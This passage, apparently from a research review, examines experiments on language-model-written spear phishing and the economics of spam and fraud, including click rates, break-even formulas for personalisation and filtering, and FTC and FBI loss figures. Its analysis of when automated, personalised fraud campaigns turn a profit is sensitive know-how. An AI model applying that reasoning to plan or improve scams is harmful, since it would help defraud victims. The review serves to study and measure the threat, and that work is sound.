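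Czybik and colleagues think that the model repeated the facts in short profiles, which kept the email close to things the recipient would recognise, but handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing them, leaving out specific details and drifting off the subject. They tested this by counting the words that each email shared with its profile. The most frequent words hardly overlapped for 70% of people with long profiles, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. The median share of a profile that reappeared in the email was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the other two groups.

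These differences look too small to explain a halving of the click rate. The last one may even point the other way, since 17% of a long profile is more material than 18% of a short one. Another possibility is that many people with long profiles are established researchers who get unsolicited conference invitations every week and have learned to ignore them. That would explain why they clicked less often on the personalised emails but as often as anyone else on the generic ones. The study can't separate the two explanations because most of its personalised emails had academic themes.

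The researchers recommend that organisations publish fewer unnecessary personal details, but their results give this limited support, because the people with the shortest profiles were the most likely to click. A name, a department and a research topic may be enough for a convincing email, and a university can hardly remove those from its website.

### One flagged message in 3,949

The paper also reports that the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only one of 3,949 emails. But the team had put its sending server on the filter's allow list, "ensuring that no emails are flagged during delivery". An allow list makes a filter accept mail from a particular sender, so a count close to zero was to be expected whatever the emails contained.

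The filter may still have scored the messages without blocking them, or the team may have run a separate test without the allow list. The paper contains no explanation, and 3,949 doesn't match the number of messages sent or delivered in any of the four groups. If the filter did score the text, the result would show that the wording almost never triggered it. But it wouldn't show how many of these emails would reach inboxes from an unknown server, where sender reputation also counts. It also wouldn't show that machine-written phishing is harder to catch than hand-written phishing, since the paper has no separate counts for the two. Controlled benchmarks that change only the text are better suited to that question.

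The click rates are for emails that the allow list let past the filter, so a real campaign would get fewer clicks per message sent if the filter stopped any of its emails.

### Where Microsoft's 54% comes from

The press has reported a much larger effect. Microsoft advertises a 54% click-through rate for "AI-automated phishing emails", 4.5 times the 12% for "standard attempts". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* and PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* repeated the comparison as a general fact about phishing. Because Microsoft screens about 5 billion emails a day, a reader could easily assume that the numbers describe real attacks.

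The 54% and 12% figures almost certainly come from a study of 101 volunteers. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) cites a Harvard-led preprint from November 2024 for the claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The published version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), contains the same profit estimate and both percentages.

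Heiding's team recruited people at and around universities with flyers and emails, and offered each of them $5. It divided them at random into four groups of about 25:

- The control group received a reworked version of an old spam email, and 12% clicked.
- A second group received an email by human experts about a research collaboration with few places left, and 54% clicked.
- A third group received emails that a language model had personalised without help, and 54% clicked.
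- The last group received model-written emails that the researchers could correct before sending, and 56% clicked.

The human experts did exactly as well as the model, although PC Gamer's headline contrasts AI phishing with "human ones". The factor of 4.5 comes from comparing careful phishing with recycled spam. It is also very imprecise, since the 12% for recycled spam amounts to three people. With groups this small, the true rates could plausibly be from 4% to 29% for the recycled spam and from 36% to 71% for the model's emails.

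The recruitment probably also widened the gap. Volunteers gave their university and field when they signed up, and the researchers told them to expect "targeted marketing emails" based on those details. That description fit an email about their own research but not recycled spam. Outside the study, people usually aren't told to expect a tailored email from a stranger.

The study also cannot show that detailed personalisation helps. The experts' email was only loosely tailored, pitching one cross-disciplinary project to people in many fields, yet it did as well as emails that mentioned individual projects and interests. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who got the faulty version clicked, compared with about five of the other 13 (38%). The volunteers' comments are more favourable to personalisation. About 40% of those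 who received model-written emails mentioned it as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group.

About half the volunteers clicked on the model-written emails, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that wrote them, flagged all 51 when the researchers asked it how suspicious they were. The test included only 18 genuine emails, so it provides little evidence of how often the model would flag genuine email by mistake.

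### Older volunteers and social media posts

In 2025 Heiding also worked with journalists on a test with older Americans. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* reports that 108 unpaid volunteers received phishing emails the reporters produced with five chatbots, and about 11% clicked. According to International Finance, the reporters generated several dozen emails and picked nine to send, as a criminal group might.

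Five of the nine emails drew clicks: two from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude. None of the emails from ChatGPT or DeepSeek did. The test wasn't designed to rank the chatbots, and its results shouldn't be used that way. If each volunteer received one email, about twelve people saw each version, and an email with a true click rate of 11% would draw no clicks from twelve people about a quarter of the time. The test does show that ordinary chatbots could write emails that got some older people to click, but it can't show whether hand-written emails would have done better or worse, because all nine were machine-written.

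Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, studied emails that language models had tailored to people's public Instagram posts. For ethical reasons, they showed screenshots to 70 paid online participants instead of sending the emails. Participants rated how suspicious each email seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Half saw model-written phishing, and the other half saw real phishing from the APWG's collection. Both groups also saw harmless business emails from the Enron archive.

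The model-written phishing had an average suspicion score of 2.75, and the real phishing 4.44. Participants who saw the model-written emails gave the harmless ones 3.11, so they found the phishing slightly less suspicious than genuine business mail. However, both of those averages are near the middle of the scale, and the harmless messages were old Enron emails, which are bound to look a little odd to people who don't know their context.

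The difference may be smaller in real inboxes, for two reasons. The APWG relies on reports, so the comparison probably leaves out the most convincing messages, which nobody noticed. The participants also weren't the people the models had written the emails for. A typical email contained one or two real details about its target and many invented names, places and organisations. A stranger can't tell which details are invented, but the target might notice at once that a supposed friend doesn't exist.

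Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues credit the advantage mainly to personal context rather than fluency. When other language models graded the emails, they rated at least 75% of the model-written ones as personalised, compared with 8.6% of the real phishing emails. The gaps were smaller for clear instructions and technical polish, which the researchers treat as measures of writing quality. But the graders found natural language, the study's most direct measure of fluency, in almost 100% of the model-written emails and only 51% of the real ones. Because the model-written emails were both more personal and better written, the comparison can't show how much either quality contributed to the advantage.

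### Why the click rates differ so much

| Test | Recipients | What they knew beforehand | Message | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | University staff | A phishing exercise was coming | Generic survey or password reset | 4% |
| Czybik and colleagues | University staff | A phishing exercise was coming | Model-written invitations, personalised | 10% |
| Reuters | Older volunteers, unpaid | They were taking part in a study | Nine emails written by chatbots | 11% |
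| Heiding and colleagues | Volunteers from universities, paid | Targeted marketing emails were coming | Reworked spam | 12% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Volunteers from universities, paid | Targeted marketing emails were coming | Model-written emails, personalised | 54% |

Personalised emails from language models drew clicks from 10% of one group and 54% of another. Much of this gap has to do with who the recipients were and what they expected. Heiding's volunteers had agreed to receive emails, so most of them presumably opened what came. The Braunschweig staff hadn't volunteered, and a week before the first phishing email they received a message telling them to delete anything suspicious and not to click on links. Czybik's team concludes that its own rates are probably too low, citing a field experiment by Baillon and colleagues (2019) in which people clicked more when nobody had warned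 them.

That is probably true of the rates, but not necessarily of the ratio between them. A warning about phishing makes people think of the familiar password-reset message, so it may protect them more from generic emails than from a plausible invitation. If so, the warning would make personalisation seem more effective than it is.

The click rate also depends on which messages are counted. Suppose a sender emails 1,000 addresses, 850 of the addresses work, 500 people open the email and 50 click. The click rate is 5% of messages sent, 5.9% of messages delivered and 10% of messages opened. Volunteers in a small study are likely to have working addresses that they check, so their click rates are closer to the last figure. A university directory, by contrast, includes people who are on holiday or have left.

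The lure can change the click rate even when the institution and the type of message stay the same. In 2024, one password-reset email drew clicks from 7.0% of Braunschweig's non-academic staff, and another drew clicks from 5.3% of its academic staff. A similar message in Czybik's experiment drew 4.1%. The researchers think training may have lowered the rate, but the audience and the named service also changed. Click rates from different studies can't show whether machines or people write better phishing, because the rates vary this much between ordinary templates. That requires a comparison within one study, with comparable recipients.

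### Fluency and personal detail

Comparisons within individual studies offer little evidence that fluency alone makes messages more deceptive. In Braunschweig, the generic GPT-4o email did about as well as the hand-written template (3.7% and 4.1%), and chance could easily account for the difference. Czybik's team also cites a test by Bethany and colleagues (2025) with 9,129 recipients at another university, where model-written messages were about as effective as human-written ones.

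However, the human writers in both cases were competent. Many spammers write poorly in their recipients' language, and the spam that Barracuda collected became more formal and grammatical as language models spread. A fraudster who used to send clumsy English may well benefit from a model. None of these experiments measured how much, because none sent the same lure in both a clumsy and a polished version.

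Personalisation has better evidence behind it, and it worked before language models were used for it. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which information about people's social networks raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. A language model can now do for three cents what used to take a skilled person seven minutes. In the Braunschweig study, the model's emails were also worse than the researcher's, but that has likely changed. Among people with public profiles, the researcher's emails drew 3.5 to 5 times as many clicks as generic mail, which shows how much more a better model could achieve with the same information. In Heiding's study, a stronger model had already matched human experts in 2024, although the sample was small. Current models are better still, so 10% probably underestimates what personalised phishing could achieve against similar staff today.

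### From a click to a loss

In all the experiments that sent emails, the researchers counted clicks, and nobody lost anything. In a real attack, the victim usually has to do more after clicking, such as enter a password on a fake page or approve a payment, and many people stop before that step. Some of the Braunschweig staff seem to have clicked despite having doubts. The few recipients of personalised emails who answered a survey afterwards said curiosity was their strongest motive, and on average they leaned towards agreeing that they had suspected something was wrong. Only 19 people answered the question about suspicion, and they had just learned that the email was fake, so some may have remembered being more suspicious than they were.

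Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click earns the sender money. For their profit calculation they used rates from legitimate online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. At those rates, the 330 clicks on Braunschweig's personalised emails would have produced between 2 and 26 victims. It's also uncertain whether personalisation raises losses as much as it raises clicks. A well-chosen invitation may attract curious people who would never type their password into an unfamiliar page, or it may build enough trust that more of the people who click do so.

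The number of clicks may matter less than it seems to an attacker who wants a way into an organisation, because a single compromised account is often enough, as Czybik's team points out. The generic emails in Braunschweig had already drawn 144 clicks, which gave such an attacker plenty of chances without any personalisation. Extra clicks matter more to a fraudster who needs many separate victims. Click rates can't measure whether language models have made BEC more convincing, because BEC often involves no link.

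## How does automation change what a campaign costs and earns?

Clicks earn a sender nothing unless some of the people who click go on to pay. The average profit per message is

profit = d · c · v · r − k

where d is the share of messages that reach the inbox, c the share of those recipients who click, v the share of clickers who pay, r the revenue from each payer and k the cost per message. Suppose half of a fraudster's messages reach the inbox, 4% of the recipients click, 1% of the clickers pay, and each payer loses $200. The average message then brings in four cents, and the campaign makes money if a message costs less than that to write and send. A language model can lower k by replacing a paid writer and raise c by making the message more convincing.

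### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

The best historical figures come from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The researchers infiltrated the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of the spam it was already sending, so that anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the advertised site. The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a basket but got an error at the checkout, and the researchers counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

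| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages the botnet tried to send | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages that receiving servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.013% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.27% |

The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million messages. Spammers for hire reportedly charged just under $80 per million at the time, and an advertiser typically kept only about half of each sale. An advertiser paying that rate would have lost money on the campaign, and sending would have had to cost a twentieth as much to break even. Since Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, Kanich and colleagues inferred that its owners were probably advertising for themselves and paying little beyond the wages of two or three good programmers. They estimated that the whole botnet could have earned about $3.5 million a year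 from pharmacy spam, far below a widely quoted claim of millions of dollars a day.

The researchers warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. Rates varied widely even between Storm's own campaigns, one of which used fake greeting cards to get people to run a program rather than buy anything. About one in 12 visitors to the copied card site ran the program, while one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy something.

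Test accounts gave some idea of d, the fraction of messages that reached an inbox. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, none did at Hotmail, and about one in 760 got past a Barracuda filter at the researchers' own department. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and 44% of the recipients would have had to click to produce the 10,522 visits. Most of the visitors probably used providers with weaker filters, and the study found many small domains that seemed to block almost nothing.

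### When personalisation pays for itself

Suppose personalising a message costs an extra p and raises the click rate from c₁ to c₂. It pays for itself if a click is worth more than

p / (d · (c₂ − c₁))

A click is worth v · r, where v is the chance that the clicker pays and r is the amount. In the Braunschweig experiment, Czybik and colleagues spent about $0.03 on each personalised email. The table shows how much a click would have to be worth to break even at their published click rates, and at the fairer rates that include only people with a public profile (calculated before rounding).

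| Personalised and generic click rates | If every message arrives | If one in 1,000 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Published: 10.0% and 3.7% | $0.48 | $476 |
| People with a profile, model-written generic email: 10.4% and 6.8% | $0.84 | $841 |
| People with a profile, hand-written generic email: 10.4% and 4.9% | $0.55 | $551 |

Storm's pharmacy spam brought in $0.26 per click, less than every figure in the table. Spending three cents on personalisation would therefore have wasted that campaign's money even if every message had reached an inbox.

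Fraud can earn much more per click. Heiding and colleagues borrowed a range from legitimate marketing, in which between 0.6% and 7.9% of clickers pay. If the same range holds for fraud, a click is worth $0.84 when each victim loses about $11 at the highest rate or $140 at the lowest. Many frauds take more. But if only one message in a thousand arrives, each victim has to lose between roughly $10,600 and $140,000.

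These thresholds assume that people who click on personalised emails are as likely to pay as people who click on generic ones, which nobody has measured. They also leave out the cost of building the software. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of Heiding's study, concludes that automation is almost always the better choice if attackers can recover that initial cost. A gang that sends a few hundred messages might not recover it.

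### How filters make campaigns unprofitable

The sender pays k for every message but earns only from those that arrive. A filter can therefore make a campaign unprofitable without blocking every message, by pushing d, the share that arrives, below k / (c · v · r).

When filters block most messages, cheap template text is easier to profit from than personalised text. A template campaign costs $80 per million messages. At a click rate of 3.7%, it breaks even if a click is worth a fifth of a cent when every message arrives, or $2.16 when one in a thousand does. At that lower delivery rate, personalising the message makes sense only if a click is worth hundreds of dollars. Better text at a few cents a message is therefore most useful to senders whose messages already get through, such as a fraudster writing from a hijacked account whose messages the recipients' filters accept.

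Filtering can also increase the volume of spam, because a sender whose messages still make a small profit after filtering earns more by sending more of them. Kanich and colleagues think content filters forced spammers to send more, which means people with weak filters may get more spam because others have strong ones.

### Why implausible scams made sense

Answering the people who reply can cost far more than sending the first message. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this to explain why so many frauds open with an absurd story. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named a different West African country, although "Nigerian scam" was already a stock phrase. Fraudsters make up the rest of the story, so they could presumably name a less suspicious country too.

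Herley argues that an absurd story saves the scammer labour. Each reply starts a long correspondence, and most people who reply to a plausible email will become suspicious before they pay. An absurd email puts those people off at the start, so the few who answer are unusually gullible and worth the effort. If a wasted conversation costs C and a successful one earns a net G, answering everybody is profitable only when the share of repliers who will eventually pay exceeds C / (G + C).

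In the invented example below, each victim pays $2,000. If a conversation costs $20 in labour, more than 1% of conversations must end in payment for the scammer to profit. The share is 0.5% for the plausible email and 6% for the absurd one.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 500 |
| Repliers who pay | 50 | 30 |
| Profit at $20 per conversation | −$100,000 | $50,000 |
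| Profit at $0.10 per conversation | $99,000 | $59,950 |

Herley didn't test this by comparing what different wordings earned. The catalogue is also a biased sample, because it contains only emails that somebody recognised as scams. But the argument explains why an email that most recipients find unconvincing could be more profitable than a convincing one.

If a language model answers the victims, conversations become nearly free and the plausible email earns more, as the last row of the table shows, because it finds more people who will pay. The fraudster then no longer has a reason to discourage anyone from replying. This follows from Herley's model, in which an attacker whose attempts cost nothing should attack everyone.

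The labour cost may not disappear. A fraudster might let a model handle the early messages and have a person take over to collect the money. People who back out at that stage would still waste the person's time, so the fraudster would still have some reason to screen them out. It is also hard to tell from the emails whether the change has happened. Better grammar isn't evidence of it, because Herley's argument is about the story, and a model can write an absurd story in perfect English.

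### Do fraudsters automate their replies?

The most direct evidence is still the FBI's statement that investment fraudsters use AI to generate thousands of conversations. The statement is credible because the bureau investigates these cases, but it doesn't establish what share of frauds work this way or how long the software runs without a person. Researchers had anticipated this use of AI. *Send to which account?* cites a 2024 discussion paper by Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky, who call the use of language models to automate scams "a looming threat" in its title.

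Opponents of fraudsters were already automating their replies in 2017, when the New Zealand online safety organisation Netsafe ran a chatbot called Re:scam that answered scam emails to waste the senders' time. Herley's model suggests that this could be very effective against human fraudsters, because fake victims lower the share of repliers who will pay. When that share is already small, a tenfold drop can cut the number of real victims a fraudster can profitably find by a factor of 1,000. But the tactic works only because conversations are expensive, and a fake victim costs the gang just a few cents if a language model writes the fraudster's replies.

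### Why models wrote more spam than BEC

Language models wrote about half of the spam in Hao's sample but only about 14% of the BEC messages. Barracuda attributes the difference to the careful targeting that BEC needs, which makes economic sense if people were still better at targeting than models. In Braunschweig, a skilled researcher took seven minutes per email and got clicks from 24.2% of recipients, compared with 10.4% for the model. If the researcher's time costs $30 an hour, an email costs $3.50 to write by hand and $0.03 to produce with the model. Writing by hand is then more profitable if a click is worth more than about $25.

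Business email compromise (BEC) easily earns enough to pay for seven minutes of a person's time. If one response in a hundred leads to a company paying a false invoice for $50,000, each response is worth $500. Pharmacy spam earns $0.26 a click, which could never cover that labor. Clicks are only roughly comparable to BEC replies, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

Mistakes also matter more in business email compromise (BEC) than in mass mailings. Heiding and colleagues' tool produced accurate profiles of its targets in 88% of cases. If one email in eight contains a wrong detail, a mailing to thousands loses some clicks, but a fraudster targeting a single finance chief may not get a second chance after a mistake.

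If this explanation is right, the 14% should rise as models improve, because people lose their advantage once a model writes equally convincing emails. One model already did in Heiding's small study. BEC gangs may also have been slow to adopt automation because it saves them so little.

### Costs that better writing doesn't remove

A sender still needs working addresses. The Storm botnet copied addresses from the hard drives of the computers it infected, but receiving servers accepted fewer than a quarter of its pharmacy messages, partly because many of the addresses were invalid.

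The sender also needs servers and domains that providers trust. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) found that spammers could buy domains in bulk for less than $1 each and replaced them once they were blocklisted. But a new domain has no history of sending mail that people want, and a language model can't create that history. Blocklisting also makes infected computers less useful for sending spam. Kanich and colleagues found that most receiving domains accepted less of a computer's spam after the computer appeared on a blocklist. More than three quarters of the computers that never appeared on the list had never reported delivering a message.

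The hardest part of a spam operation to replace was the account that received customers' payments. Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and placed more than 100 orders for the medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software it advertised. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of these goods, weighted by spam volume, and one of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, accounted for more than 60%. A seller who lost a web server could rent another for about $30 a month. The researchers couldn't find anyone who would provide a new card-payment account in less than five days, and the companies that offered them held back part of the seller's money in case of trouble. The difficulty of replacing an account also helps explain why sellers usually shipped something, since customers who received nothing would have reversed their payments and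 put the account at risk.

That bottleneck applied to goods people bought by card. Victims of investment fraud or false invoices often send the money directly, so the criminal doesn't need a shop's bank, but the money still has to go where the victim's bank can't recover it. Herley points out that criminals can steal passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", people who pass the money on. If a gang's mules can handle ten accounts a week, an email that doubles the click rate brings in more passwords but no more money until the gang finds more mules.

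## What does bulk email cost the people who receive it?

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress. A fairly small part of this, $569 million, was reported by people who said a fraudster first reached them by email. Businesses lost far more, about $3 billion, to business email compromise (BEC), though much of that mail isn't sent in bulk. Spam also takes time and attention from people who lose no money to it, and the best-known estimate puts that cost at about a hundred times what spammers earned.

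### Reported losses

The $15.9 billion comes from 3 million reports. In 2024, 2.6 million reports totaled $12.5 billion. About half of the 2025 total, $7.9 billion, went to investment scams. Another $3.5 billion went to impostors, such as people posing as a bank or government agency.

The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, covers internet crime against people and businesses. In 2025 it received 191,561 complaints about phishing or spoofing, more than about any other crime, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*. IC3 lists total losses of $20.877 billion, including $8.6 billion from investment fraud and $3 billion from business email compromise (BEC). The FBI and FTC totals can't be added together because the FTC's database includes reports from IC3.

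Phishing and spoofing cost victims only $215 million directly, or about $1,100 per complaint. The consumer technology site Techlicious notes that the category also covers deceptive texts and calls, and that criminals can later use stolen accounts for other frauds. Some of the harm that starts with a phishing email is therefore counted in other fraud categories.

### How much of it starts with an email?

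Email was the most commonly reported way scammers contacted people in 2024, for the second year running, according to the FTC. In 2025, text messages led in the number of reports and social media led in money lost. The Better Business Bureau, a network of nonprofits that handles consumer complaints, instead lists phone calls, email and text messages, in that order, as the most reported methods in its 2025 data (BBB, 2026). ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports a survey of victims in which email's share fell only from 30% to 27% between 2024 and 2025, while the share for text messages and messaging apps rose from 20% to 30%. Text scams seem to have overtaken email scams mainly by growing, since email fraud has hardly declined.

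The order changes again if we count only reports of an actual loss. In the table below, the shares come from the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) and the amounts from Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). We calculated the last column from the other two.

| How the fraud began | Share of reports with a loss | Reported losses in 2025 | Average loss compared with email |
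|---|---|---|---|
| Website or app | 31% | $1.1 billion | 0.6 times |
| Social media | 28% | $2.1 billion | 1.3 times |
| Phone call | 11% | $1.1 billion | 1.8 times |
| Email | 10% | $569 million | 1 |
| Text message | 7% | $639 million | 1.6 times |

Munis (2026) reports in *Americans lost $2.1 billion to social media scams last year* that combined losses through phone calls, texts and email rose by more than 20% in a year.

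The $569 million is a minimum even for reported losses. The five methods in the table add up to $5.5 billion, about a third of the losses reported to the FTC. Most of the other reports presumably didn't say how the fraud began. If email's share of the remaining losses were the same as its share of the $5.5 billion, its total would be about $1.6 billion.

Email produces many reports but few losses. The Kansas City Fed's *The Future of Financial Fraud* suggests that traditional channels such as calls and emails may raise more suspicion than newer ones. People also report different things depending on the channel. Someone who recognises a phishing email can report it without having lost anything. But more than 40% of the people who lost money through social media had ordered something from an advert, and these buyers usually discover the fraud only when the goods don't arrive.

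### Why nobody knows the true total

A 2021 study by Anderson, cited by the FTC, found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. Victims reported losing $12.5 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates that actual losses could have been as high as $195.9 billion. Dividing the reported losses by 0.048 gives a higher figure, $260 billion, but assumes that people who lose $50 are as likely to complain as people who lose their savings.

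Estimates of losses vary widely even for a single age group. People aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion in 2025, but the FTC estimates that they lost between $13 billion and $119.5 billion, depending on the method. It acknowledges that underreporting "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*). The Consumer Federation of America (2026) uses FBI data to project losses of $26.1 billion a year in California alone, more than the FBI's total for all complaints.

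The FTC also collected no reports during the 2025 government shutdown, so the rise since 2024 may be somewhat larger than it looks.

### Who loses most?

People aged 60 and over lose the most money. They reported nearly $7.75 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about 37% of all losses, according to the news site CyberScoop. People in their 30s and 40s reported $4.6 billion, according to *New FBI Report* from AARP, the American association for older people.

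A small number of very large losses make up most of the money older Americans report losing to fraud. Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, reports that about 123,000 people aged 60 and over told the FTC they had lost money, an average of roughly $24,000 each. The 6% who lost more than $100,000 accounted for 70% of the total, while the other 94% lost a little under $8,000 on average. The median loss was highest among people aged 80 and over, at $2,000. Only 46% of fraud reports to the FTC gave an age, so these figures leave out many victims.

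The Kansas City Fed cites FTC data in which people in their 20s reported losing money more often than people in their 70s, so older people aren't necessarily easier to deceive. They often have more to lose, and Novak notes that Americans between 62 and 80 hold about half of the country's wealth. The age figures cover every kind of contact, and phone calls were the costliest for people aged 80 and over, so the figures are weak evidence of who loses most to email.

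### How much of the loss is due to AI?

The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of that year's total losses. A complaint counted as AI-related if it referred to AI, according to PYMNTS, so the count depends on what victims knew or suspected.

SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". It is probably too low, but it isn't a strict minimum because it may include fraud committed without AI. A complaint could mention AI because the fraudster was selling a fake AI trading program, and the FTC's testimony describes deceptive claims about AI products as increasingly common. Some victims may also blame AI for a message that a person wrote.

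Complaints about business email compromise (BEC) can understate how often senders use AI. Businesses reported just over $30 million in losses to AI-related BEC, about 1% of all BEC losses, yet language models had written at least 14% of the BEC messages in Barracuda's sample. If those messages earned as much on average as the others, they would account for about $420 million. Even this wouldn't be the harm that AI caused, because many of the fraudsters would have written their own messages without a language model. That harm is the difference between what people lost and what they would have lost without AI, which can't be calculated from complaints.

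The timing doesn't point to a large effect either. Losses reported to the FTC roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022, from about $3 billion to nearly $9 billion, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out. They then rose by about three quarters over the next three years. The FTC attributes the growth since 2020 largely to a sharp increase in the number of people losing $100,000 or more. AI may have helped fraudsters win some of those large sums, but over the same period losses also grew eightfold through social media, where fraudsters can reach people simply by buying adverts.

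Some organisations infer AI's role from a rise in complaints. The National Consumers League's *Top Ten Scams Report* says that phishing and spoofing scams nearly doubled in 2025 "as AI-Powered Fraud Surges". The League analysed 1,376 complaints, and its vice president, John Breyault, links the increase to "widespread evidence" that scammers use AI to write better pitches. The Barracuda study supports the claim that scammers use AI, but their use of it does not show that AI caused the increase. Small collections of complaints can also show different trends. The median loss from phishing and spoofing rose from $1,000 to $2,060 in the League's data, while the median loss from all scams fell from $130 to $93 in the BBB's data.

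There is no sign yet that AI has shifted the burden towards older people. AARP reports that older adults bore $352 million, or 39%, of the AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of all losses.

### Time, attention and lost mail

Most people who receive spam lose no money to it, but they still have to identify and delete it. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. They put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants who advertised through them at about $200 million, so society lost about $100 for every dollar that spam brought in.

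According to a passage quoted by Hern (2012) in *The economics of spam*, the estimate includes the time people waste on unwanted adverts, the important messages they miss, the services that prevent spam, and server hardware, which needed more than five times the capacity it would have without spam. The revenue figure draws on work by computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations, as Kanich and colleagues did with the Storm botnet.

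Rao and Reiley estimated the cost of users' time by multiplying the number of spam messages that get past filters by the cost of dealing with each one. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who discussed their paper at a conference, gives the number as 900,000 a day. This is almost certainly meant to be 900 million, since at 900,000 a day each message would have to cost about $60 for the total to reach $20 billion a year. At 900 million messages a day, five seconds per message and $25 an hour, the time alone would cost about $11 billion a year.

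The ratio of 100 to 1 is only approximate. It compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so including costs in other countries would raise it. Digitopoly puts the spammers' benefit at around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67 to 1. An earlier version of the paper, by Reiley and Rao (2012), also gives a cost of $100, but per dollar of profit, which is smaller than revenue. They compared spam with other activities that harm bystanders and found its ratio at least 100 times higher than that of car pollution and three times higher than that of car theft.

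Some people who buy from spam benefit from it. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat non-deceptive commercial spam as a form of advertising and argue that there is a "non-trivial demand" for receiving it. This objection is fair in principle but makes little difference to the total. If buyers spent $200 million and got $400 million in value, their net gain of $200 million would offset only 1% of the $20 billion.

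The ratio is also a poor measure of the harm from fraud, because a successful fraud moves money from the victim to the criminal. Suppose we add the $3 billion that victims lost to BEC in 2025 to both the cost and the revenue in the 2012 figures. The cost rises to $23 billion and the revenue to $3.2 billion, so the ratio falls from 100 to about 7, even though victims are $3 billion worse off.

The $20 billion estimate is now fourteen years old and isn't reliable as a current cost. Since it was made, spam's share of email has fallen from about 72% to 45%, people receive more of their messages outside email, and the value of their time has risen. Updating it would require current figures for how many spam messages reach American inboxes and how long people spend on each.

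Filters save time but also block some wanted mail, as Justin Rao pointed out in an interview with Wood (2012) in *The surprising economics of spam*. These false positives can matter even when they are rare. Deleting a spam message costs about 3.5 cents on the assumptions above, so a missing invoice that causes $350 of trouble costs as much as deleting 10,000 spam messages. Wanted mail can also get lost in a crowded inbox, and some criminals flood a mailbox deliberately so that its owner misses a bank's warning.

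People who have learned to expect fraud also become suspicious of genuine mail. AARP sensibly tells its readers to verify unsolicited contacts independently, but a phone call to the bank takes much longer than deleting a message. It also harms honest senders when customers ignore their mail. If people trust phishing as much as genuine mail, as participants did in the screenshot experiment by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, warning them to be more careful will make them reject more of both.

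### Automated mail that isn't fraud

Senders who aren't trying to steal anything also use language models to write unwanted mail. Several companies sell "AI sales representatives", software that looks for likely customers, emails each one and follows up if they don't answer. This mail can be legal under the CAN-SPAM Act.

Personalised bulk email may take more of each recipient's time than older advertising did. People can delete an obvious template after reading the subject line, but a message that mentions their latest project looks as if a person wrote it, so they may read to the end before realising it was automated. If that takes 20 seconds and their time is worth $25 an hour, each message costs them 14 cents, more than four times the three cents that Czybik and colleagues spent on writing a personalised email. The sender has no reason to take that cost into account. This is an inference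 from how the messages work, not a measured cost.

Public bodies have a different problem, because they can't just delete what citizens send them. In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles area, received more than 20,000 comments opposing proposed rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board voted the rules down in June. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that markets its software as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. When the district's staff contacted a small number of the supposed authors, at least three replied that they knew nothing about the messages.

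Defenders of advocacy software argue that it helps people express views they hold, and campaigns handed out form letters for supporters to sign long before language models existed. A supporter who approves a machine-written letter has still taken part. The three people who knew nothing about their letters had not, but such a small check can't show how many of the other comments were genuine or whether the comments changed the vote. The time staff spend is easier to estimate. At two minutes each, reading 20,000 comments takes about 670 hours. Staff can quickly group and count form letters, but they have to read letters one by one when a model has worded each differently.

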